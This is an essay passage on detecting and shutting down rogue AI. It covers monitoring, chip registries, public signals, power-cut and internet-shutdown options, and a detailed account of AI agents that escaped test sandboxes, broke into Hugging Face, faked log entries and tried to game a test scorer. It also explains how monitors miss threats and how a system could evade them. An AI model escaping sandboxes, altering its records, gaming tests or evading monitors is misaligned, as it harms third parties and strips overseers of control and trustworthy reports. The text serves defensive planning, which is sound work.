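These calculations assume the probabilities, but history might offer some evidence about them. In the blog post *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that even technological revolutions have had little lasting effect on the balance between attack and defense. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok suggests the balance has changed so little because attackers also have to defend themselves. A hacker needs good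 security, and an invader has to hold what it conquers. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

Tabarrok's follow-up post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance*, adds an economic explanation. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the main result was bulletproof glass and armored cars. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any defense that costs less than the carrier. He compares people who expect attackers to win with those who predicted that civilization would collapse when oil ran short, because both extrapolate the threat while assuming nobody adapts to it.

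Critics doubted that his data measure the balance at all. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, pointed out that strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Others noted that people put valuable things online only when they can protect them, so a low share of losses might just mean that people keep things offline when they cannot defend them. Encryption seems to be a clear counterexample to the claim that the balance rarely changes, because it shifted far toward defense. Governments could break each other's codes in the Second World War, but anyone can now download encryption that probably no government can break directly.

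O'Keefe also argued that the long-run average is the wrong measure. Stronger states have often conquered weaker ones during a temporary advantage, and a later recovery of the balance does not help the conquered people. He added that the worst wars have become deadlier, but moved away from this claim after a commenter argued that the data are too noisy to establish a trend.

O'Keefe's most important point is that Tabarrok's explanation might not apply to an AI, which may not have to protect itself from its own weapons as human attackers do. His crude example is a system that makes the air unbreathable. People would need sealed buildings to survive, while an AI with automated power plants and factories would lose very little. A commenter on his post went further, arguing that wars between people are a poor guide because the winners usually want somewhere habitable to live, and that a better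 comparison might be what people have done to rainforests or buffalo. O'Keefe partly agreed, but replied that people still need to ask whether they could defend what an AI would have to seize, such as the systems that control nuclear weapons.

This objection is weaker for a rogue AI that still depends on human workers, because it would have to protect them or lose its infrastructure. Defenders therefore have a reason to monitor how much of the economy can run without people. Tabarrok's economic argument also holds only if defenders have time to adapt. The navy can adapt to cheap drones only if it survives the first attack and an affordable defense exists. A commenter on his second post argued that the balance between attack and defense recovers only if defenders adapt faster than it shifts. If so, a long record of recovery from slow shifts doesn't show that defenders would recover from a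 fast one, which recursive self-improvement might produce.

Another objection is that the balance between attack and defense differs for each attacker, defender and goal, so a defense that helps in one conflict can hurt in another. For example, a country that protects its own population thoroughly against disease has less to fear from releasing a biological weapon. The roles can also reverse. If a rogue AI is running in a well-guarded data center, the people who want to switch it off are the attackers, and the security that kept thieves out now protects the AI. Defenders therefore have to consider which conflicts each technology affects and which side it helps in each.

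### The defender's head start

Defenders would be better placed if they got each new capability before attackers did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why they often might. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let smaller developers reproduce old capabilities, but also let the developers with the most compute reach new ones. A dangerous capability would therefore probably appear first at a large laboratory and spread later. In the meantime, the laboratory could use its model to find and repair software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

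In the software model, if the defender finds all ten flaws before the attacker starts searching, the attacker finds none, even if it later becomes just as skilled. But the head start has to be long enough. Open-weight models lag in hacking by six to seven months, which might be enough time to repair widely used software, but not to refit the world's buildings with air filters. Publishing a model's weights would end the head start at once, and theft might too. Pilz and colleagues also warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so strongly that even a superior model could not protect people.

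The argument that defenders benefit from a head start mainly concerns misuse and accidents involving weaker models that come later. It fails if the first system with the capability is itself the rogue, because the attacker then has the head start. Suppose its developer asks it to find the flaws in a country's power grid. It could report 95 out of 100 and keep five for itself, choosing which flaws remain. Other laboratories would have to find those five with weaker models. Keeping a dangerous model private protects the public from criminals who might misuse it, but it also makes this search harder by depriving outside defenders of a system that could match the rogue.

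Defenders could keep some of their head start if a model becomes very good at finding flaws while its developer can still control it. Repairs made with its help would stay in place when a later model went rogue, but they would protect only against the flaws that the earlier model was able to find.

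## Detecting a rogue system

Defenders can use a head start only if they detect a rogue system before it takes its next step. They may have years to do this, or only hours. The hidden project described earlier would need years to catch up with laboratories that had frozen their software, so even yearly inspections would have several chances to find it. But in July 2026, AI agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single server at the company Hugging Face to controlling several of its server clusters.

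The laboratory that runs a system can observe it most closely and act soonest. Cloud companies, chip makers, power companies and the public see much less, but their observations do not depend on the laboratory's honesty or attention.

### Records inside the laboratory

A laboratory can record the commands a model runs, the network connections it opens and the passwords it uses. Security software looks for suspicious network activity, such as a program probing one machine after another. The laboratory can also record the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and another AI model can read that text for signs of deception or attempts to get around restrictions.

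After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response this quick would be fast enough to interrupt many attacks.

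Monitoring of this kind misses a model that does not write down its plans, and it fails if the model can alter the records. It also covers only the systems the laboratory knows are running. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down everything using the family of models behind the attack, then found one more version on July 29. Outsiders normally see none of these records, so they learn of a problem only when the laboratory decides to tell them.

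### Rented machines and registered chips

Once a system has escaped, the cloud provider whose machines it rents is probably best placed to observe it. The provider knows who opened the account, how they pay, how many chips they use and which addresses their machines contact, and it can get most of this information within minutes. "Know your customer" rules, like those for banks, would make providers verify who is renting large amounts of compute. But providers usually don't look at what their customers are computing, so if a human helper rents the machines and pays the bills, a rogue AI could look like any other small software company. Inspecting every customer's work would reveal more, but it would also give the inspectors a great deal of power over honest customers.

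A chip registry would record the owner and location of each advanced AI chip from the factory onward. Manufacturers and sellers would supply the information, and inspectors could compare it with the chips they find in a data center. Inspectors might take weeks or months to discover that chips are missing, depending on how often they check.

Location checks could make this much faster. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometers is therefore at most

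200 · t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. Busy networks add delay, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Checks from several servers narrow down the location. The method works only while the key stays secret and inside the chip.

Registries and location checks would be most useful against a government or company that is secretly collecting chips. They would not reveal a rogue AI running on registered chips in their expected locations, because neither method shows what a chip is doing.

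### Why large clusters are easier to find

Chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so companies put tens of thousands of them close together on very fast networks. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. The power company knows about such a site long before it opens because it has to supply the connection. Satellites can photograph the construction and the cooling equipment, and may detect the heat once the site is running. Anyone who buys satellite images can therefore look for new sites, and months of warning are realistic.

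Running copies of a finished model leaves much less evidence. Suppose one copy fits on a server with eight chips. A system with 1,000 chips could run 125 copies, with five servers at each of 25 cloud providers. The copies can work on separate tasks and exchange short messages, so they do not need to be close together. Together they would use 1.5 megawatts, spread over buildings that already use far more. Satellite images would not reveal them, and each provider would see one small customer. Somebody would have to combine records from many providers to notice that these customers were connected.

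A rogue system is harder to find if it is scattered across many machines, but slow connections between them would make it harder to train a large successor. A shortage of compute would already make that difficult. To improve faster, the system would need more chips, preferably in a large cluster, which would make it easier to find. Monitoring large amounts of compute could therefore limit self-improvement even if nobody found the first copies. Such monitoring would do little against a system that already has the skills to attack a hospital or a bank.

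Monitoring large sites also fails when the rogue AI is still inside the laboratory that built it. The data center is already known, and a satellite image would look the same whether or not the staff still controlled the AI.

### Public traces

Outsiders can also look for what a system does in public. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether open-source intelligence (investigation using public information) could detect a loss of control over AI. They reviewed existing research and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the investigation of weapons programs.

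One analysis covers two threats. In the first, an agent escapes and gathers resources on its own. In the second, an agent that an institution legitimately deployed exceeds its intended limits. The analysis gives priority to the second threat because it requires no abilities that AI lacks today. The example it gives is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

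The paper lists 12 signals and rates how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal. These are eight of them:

| Signal | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users that show an AI system manipulating people or pursuing its own goals | High | High |
| Work far beyond what the task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models for others | Medium | High |
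| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Leaked keys and unusual activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Activity that continues without human pauses | Medium | Low |

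The evidence is strongest for posted conversations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used them to document hundreds of incidents of concerning behavior. Most of the other ratings depend on the specialists' judgment. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed loss of control, and that public information alone is not enough to detect one in real time or with high confidence. They also expect outsiders to see less as organizations move AI from the cloud to their own machines.

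Bollinger and colleagues are most optimistic about monitoring traffic to companies that run AI models, which they call the most reliable structural detection point available. The best models increasingly need large amounts of compute to reason, and only a few cloud companies can provide it, so an agent has to keep sending them requests. But the cloud companies see that traffic and the public mostly does not, so the method depends more on industry than the paper suggests. It would also miss a system that runs its own copy of a model on rented chips and never needs to contact another company's model.

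A capable system could read the same list and suppress whatever signals it easily can. The paper gives nonstop activity a low rating because it is easy to mimic. Signals that are hard to suppress, such as very heavy compute use, should remain useful for longer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Three weeks after the paper appeared, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The attack tested almost every kind of detection.

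OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents worked in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. They had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

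Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents that got stuck on these looked for other ways to pass.

The behavior had started in training two months earlier. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, and agents began using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

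On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, monitoring software detected something probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but advised that the test could continue. The agents kept going until they overloaded Artifactory on July 4. Investigators then discovered the break-in, took the service offline and replaced it. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, before the incident response leads had understood the significance of the agents' use of Artifactory as a message board.

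The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the replacement service went online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Late on July 8, an agent discovered it could leave messages in folder names. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were running the research model.

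On July 10, an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online. Early on July 11, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its secrets. Another agent was running commands on a server by that afternoon. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues agree, but think most of the agents were looking for information about the automated scorer rather than for answers. The agents could already work out the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was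 not running that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when software that uses AI to sort security alerts connected several signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Security staff had cut off the attackers by July 13, and the company announced the breach on July 16. The company could have reacted sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account of the company's longer report, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority. The agents had also sent their commands through ordinary public websites and encoded what they stole. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

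OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its research systems. The investigation found Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request, because Hugging Face had already canceled credentials after the attack.

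### How long detection took

The delays differed widely from one stage to the next:

| What agents did | Who noticed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through Artifactory, May 26 | A team at OpenAI | Little or none | Agents continued to use the message board |
| Took control of Artifactory, June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring software, June 27, though it detected only the network probing | 1 day | Staff let the test continue |
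| Kept control of Artifactory | OpenAI's investigators, July 5 | 9 days | OpenAI replaced the service and resumed testing |
| Broke into Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | At most 2.5 days | Hugging Face cut off access |
| The same break-in | OpenAI, July 20 | 9 days | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| Attacked OpenAI's research systems, July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring software | Same day | Staff began stopping the tests 5.5 hours after the alert |

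These times come mainly from the two companies. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to events between June 26 and July 13 and did not ask them to assess its own response.

Sensors often detected the activity quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards, while people worked out what it meant and decided to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly summarizes the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Fifty-five days passed between the first noticed internet access and the discovery that the company's agents had attacked another company. Even the short delay on July 19 was harmful, because agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software, before staff began stopping the tests.

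OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company now knows what that attack looked like, and a monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on June 27.

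None of the methods available to outsiders would have helped much. The models were running on OpenAI's own chips in a known place, so a registry or satellite would have shown nothing unusual. The agents also did not need to buy access to a model from another company. The attack fits one of the signals in the paper on open-source intelligence, since hundreds of agents used expert hacking skills to cheat on a test, but the victim recognized this only after the break-in.

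OpenAI could still end the tests once it understood what was happening, so the agents did not meet the definition of a rogue AI given at the start. The case measures how quickly people notice unauthorized behavior, which is an earlier and probably easier problem.

### False alarms

The decision on June 27 is easier to understand if most alerts are harmless. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so staff should expect some activity that looks like hacking. Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

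Let p be the share of agent runs that are really out of control, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then

p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and ten of them are out of control. Its detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 10 real alerts and 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in a thousand is real. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs about 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff who see that many false alarms will start to dismiss alerts, and a rule to pause anything they cannot explain would constantly interrupt ordinary work.

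Catching all ten bad runs instead of 99% of them would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%. Adding a second, independent check as accurate as the original would do almost as well, and a third would raise the share to about 91%. If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, each added check helps much less, as with the overlapping layers of defense in the earlier example.

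A large group of rogue agents is easier to recognize than a single careful one, which would not leave a pattern of related alerts. If 700 of the million agents were out of control, about 6.5% of the alerts would be real even with the original detector, and many would involve the same service or victim. Hugging Face found its intruders by connecting signals in this way.

### A system that tries to hide

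The agents in July made little effort to hide from people. They discussed their plans in their chains of thought, sent tens of thousands of readable messages and had already crashed the service they depended on. OpenAI still took nine days to connect them to the attack, so a system that hid its activity could probably go unnoticed for longer. The number of undetected incidents is also unknown, because the known ones are only those that somebody detected.

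The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Some developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the records contain such faked entries. All those found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

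OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the records it gave the investigators, and neither report explains the discrepancy. Either way, defenders should not store the only record of a system's behavior where that system might be able to change it.

Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack using an AI they could not fully trust. The records were far too long for people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious. They saw no evidence that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. One of the investigators,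 writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

Hiding is still difficult, especially for a large group, because agents that avoid leaving messages cannot coordinate as easily. Records held by different organizations also make hiding harder. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face could link their investigations because both companies' records contained the same credentials, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The agents would have had to alter both sets of records to conceal the connection. A world with many independent companies and governments has more such records, including those that rival states keep on one another, but they help only if their owners compare them in time.

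## Shutting down a system that has escaped

Once defenders recognize a rogue system, they have to stop it everywhere it is running and keep it from restarting. This was comparatively easy with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because their models ran on OpenAI's chips. A system that had copied its model elsewhere would have survived a shutdown of those chips.

### What an escaped system needs

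An escaped system needs access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An agent without a copy of them must send requests to a model on someone else's servers, and it stops working when those requests go unanswered. An agent that has copied them can run on any server large enough to hold them. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A laboratory that limits how fast data can leave its servers therefore gives its staff much more time to notice the copying.

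The system also needs machines, and usually money to rent them. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year, and the hidden fleet of 125 such servers described earlier would cost about $26 million a year. Stolen computing time is free, but the system loses it whenever an owner cleans up a hacked machine.

RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures four skills a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, copying its weights out of a laboratory, getting them running on new machines and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when tested on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass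 identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

That conclusion no longer describes current models. The institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained internet access within two days of losing their first route. The tests may still overstate the danger in one respect, because an escaped system might not get ten attempts when a failed one can alert the people looking for it.

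### Closing accounts and stopping the model

Defenders would normally start with the measure that does the least damage. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the options in six steps, starting with monitoring. Cutting electricity comes last because it does the most damage and is the least precise.

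A simple rule explains this order. Suppose that p is the probability that a suspicious system really is rogue, H is the harm that acting now would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile when

p > C / H

If H is $10 million and closing a cloud account would cost an innocent customer $10,000, the provider should close it even at a probability of 0.1%. If the only option is to shut down a building and lose $5 million of business, the probability has to reach 50%. Cheap measures therefore suit the first hours, when most alerts are still false alarms.

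The first active step is to revoke the system's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other machines. This limits what it can reach, but it fails if the system has accounts that nobody knows about. Revoking credentials one at a time could also warn the system, which might use the remaining ones to create more. Defenders would do better to find as many as they can and revoke them together, although the system can keep acting while they search.

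A cloud provider can block a customer's passwords and stop its machines. It can also preserve the contents of the machines' disks, which investigators need to learn where else the system has gone. Closing an account works well when the system openly rents its machines from one company, but badly when it has spread copies across many providers.

The developer can go further and shut down the model itself. This stops every agent that depends on the developer's servers, but has no effect on copies running elsewhere. Stopping everything may be difficult even inside a laboratory. OpenAI had to shut down another version of its model six days after its staff believed they had finished.

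The tools for stopping a model might run on machines the model has broken into. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the July agents took over a big part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI regained control, but the agents had obtained credentials for the company's monitoring software, and a system trying to avoid shutdown could have looked for the shutdown software too. A switch that works only through the network it is supposed to cut off is a poor last resort, so somebody should be able to reach the machines in person and turn them off by hand.

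If the developer cannot act, the operator of the data center can switch off the servers or unplug their network cables. If the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its systems, someone has to disconnect the data center from outside. A large data center has many network connections, run by several private companies, and the system can keep communicating if the authorities miss even one. According to Colgan and colleagues, the legal powers to order such a disconnection in the United States are unsuitable, untested or both.

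### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut in a medium-sized emergency, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware but no developer can switch it off. In a minor incident, the developer or cloud provider would deal with the problem. In a threat to civilization, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

In their example, a medium-sized company licenses a leading laboratory's model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The model runs on rented space in a shared data center. The license restricts what the company may build and sell, but gives the laboratory no control over the adapted agent or its machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the company's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of them.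 It also extorts money, describes the payments as consulting fees, and sends the company false logs that look normal.

Each earlier defense fails for an ordinary reason: the laboratory can't switch the system off, the company sees nothing unusual, and the defenders can't revoke credentials they don't know about. A capable system could also cause such failures deliberately, by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. The July agents did not do this. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the attack as proceeding almost like a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

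Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Officials have to find the right building, and backup power can keep it running. There are also several legal and institutional uncertainties, including who has the authority to give the order. Cutting the power in one country also doesn't stop machines in another.

Nobody wrote American electricity law with a rogue AI in mind. Grid operators can already order utilities to cut off customers when power is short, so the equipment and the chain of command exist, but their purpose is to keep the grid stable. In a rogue AI emergency, the grid might be working perfectly while a computer in one state harmed patients in another. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the difficulty of cutting the power as primarily legal, with technical problems on top.

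If private companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route. A judge could order a data center to shut a system down, or eventually order its disconnection. But court orders take time, and a system that can copy itself in 13 minutes could spread before a judge rules. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They also find that current policy proposals deal mostly with who should decide to stop a system and say little about how to carry out the decision.

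Backup power is the main physical obstacle. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers kept running on their own supplies after losing the grid. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has had similar events. alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on two failures of high-voltage lines there, after which about 70 data centers switched to backup power in July 2024 and about 40 in February 2025. According to bobgottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a substation fire left some Virginia data centers on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025. Backup power would also keep data centers running if a government cut the line.

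Backup power runs out much sooner at a large site. A big diesel generator burns roughly 270 liters of fuel per megawatt-hour. The 150-megawatt cluster described earlier would need almost a million liters a day, or about 30 tanker trucks, so police could shut it down by blocking the road. A single eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts and would need under 80 liters a day, so a 2,000-liter tank could keep it going for almost a month. Losing the grid would not affect data centers that generate all their own power.

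Cutting off many large sites at once could also endanger the grid, because power stations have to reduce their output as quickly as demand falls. Both Virginia line failures removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, which the grid operator could handle, but one of its senior managers told the Journal he worried about a sudden loss of 3,000 or 5,000. Shutting sites down in stages would be safer for the grid, but it would give the AI system more warning.

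Legislators could remove these obstacles fairly cheaply by defining the emergency in advance and requiring large data centers to have a manual switch that also disconnects the generators. But criminals or hostile governments might use the switch too, and a rogue AI might use it to turn off the machines of the people defending against it. The switch should therefore work only by hand, with more than one person present.

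### Measures for the whole world

None of this would stop a system that already runs in dozens of countries. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that a government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice if such a system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized "tool AI" built to fight the rogue AI.

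A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose in the upper air, and they produce a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. In 1962 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometers away.

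The pulse reaches everything within sight of the explosion. For a height h above an Earth of radius R, that is a circle on the ground with radius

R · arccos(R / (R + h))

A nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would send an electromagnetic pulse over a circle with a radius of about 2,200 kilometers, an area of about 15 million square kilometers. Covering the world's 149 million square kilometers of land would take at least ten explosions, even if the circles fitted together perfectly. The strength of the pulse varies across each circle, and it might not destroy servers inside metal racks and concrete buildings. It would be more likely to harm power grids, water systems and hospitals. Other nuclear states might also mistake the launches for an attack on them. A government would cause enormous damage for an uncertain effect on the AI, and might leave the defenders with fewer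 working computers than an AI that had prepared for the attack.

A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. Independent networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, the rest of the internet can no longer find it. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in October 2021 and went offline for about six hours, partly because its engineers had lost the tools they would normally have used to fix the problem.

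Doing the same to the whole internet is much harder. According to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua's account of Vermeer's analysis, the network has so many cables and so much redundancy that disconnecting it could be practically impossible. Thousands of organizations run its networks, which engineers designed to route traffic around failures. A partial shutdown might still help by separating copies of the AI that need to coordinate, cutting off their income and slowing their spread. But copies on machines that still had power would keep running, and banks, shops and hospitals would lose services they depend on. Defenders would also lose the connections they use to share warnings and repairs.

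Tool AI would be software built only to find and disable the rogue. It could hunt for copies and delete them, or spread through networks and use up computing power the rogue could otherwise use. Of the three measures, only this one could distinguish a rogue AI from a hospital's computer. But it would need to break into other people's machines and survive attempts to remove it, which are the same abilities that make a rogue AI dangerous. It would have to be strong enough that the rogue couldn't defeat it or take it over, and its makers would then have to trust it, as with defensive AI in general. If it worked, it would do less harm than the other two measures, but someone would have to build and test it before the emergency.

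Vermeer's findings give little reason to expect that any of the three options would reliably defeat a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. The early hours therefore matter more, because the less drastic measures work only while the system is still in a few places.

### Deciding without knowing who is attacking

Even a government with good tools might not know whether to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different participants. In each two-hour run, the participants played senior national security officials who had to advise the American president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

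In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, officials learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

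Participants kept returning to the question of who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses from the United States. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

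Participants looked for actions that would make sense in every case, and settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These actions would help even if officials later blamed the wrong culprit. But participants did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, how to switch off some systems without switching off all of them, or what the wider effects would be.

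They also lacked a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly, a tested means of counterattack, and backups for systems such as finance, food and health care. In one run, participants realized they could not coordinate over ordinary telephones or the internet, because the AI would probably have compromised both. All four groups wished they already had a channel to China for this kind of emergency. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

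That last judgment partly reflects the game's design. The scenario started with a successful attack and then jumped ahead a week, when the agents had spread worldwide, so participants had no chance to stop them early. The exercise also did not test whether any measure would work. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations, and 17 were current or former officials. The finding about attribution is more convincing because it came up in every run and follows from the choices rather than from the AI's assumed abilities.

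A multipolar world makes this problem worse because there are more plausible culprits. A rogue AI could also turn rival governments against each other by imitating one side's hackers. Rivals could clear themselves by sharing records, but they would be slower to do so during a crisis if they had never done it before.

### Plans made in advance

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for responding after people have lost control of AI systems. It sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible and divides the rest into two types. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately resists the people trying to stop it. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how their systems interact, for example when many AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene.

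For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. They act in seconds and are easy to reset. Adversarial incidents call for deliberate steps of increasing severity, because the opponent adapts to each one. These steps come in three classes:

| Class | Against a deliberate adversary | Against an accidental loss of control |
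|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying access to compute, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power and production | Shutdowns across several countries, separating their infrastructure |

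The division is useful for planning, but defenders might not know at first which type they face. The agents in July were only trying to pass a test, yet some behaved like adversaries. It would be safer to install circuit breakers for both types, and to assume an adversary until investigators rule one out. An adversary might also learn what triggers a breaker and set it off on purpose, so a breaker that could black out a city needs stricter conditions than one that pauses a training run.

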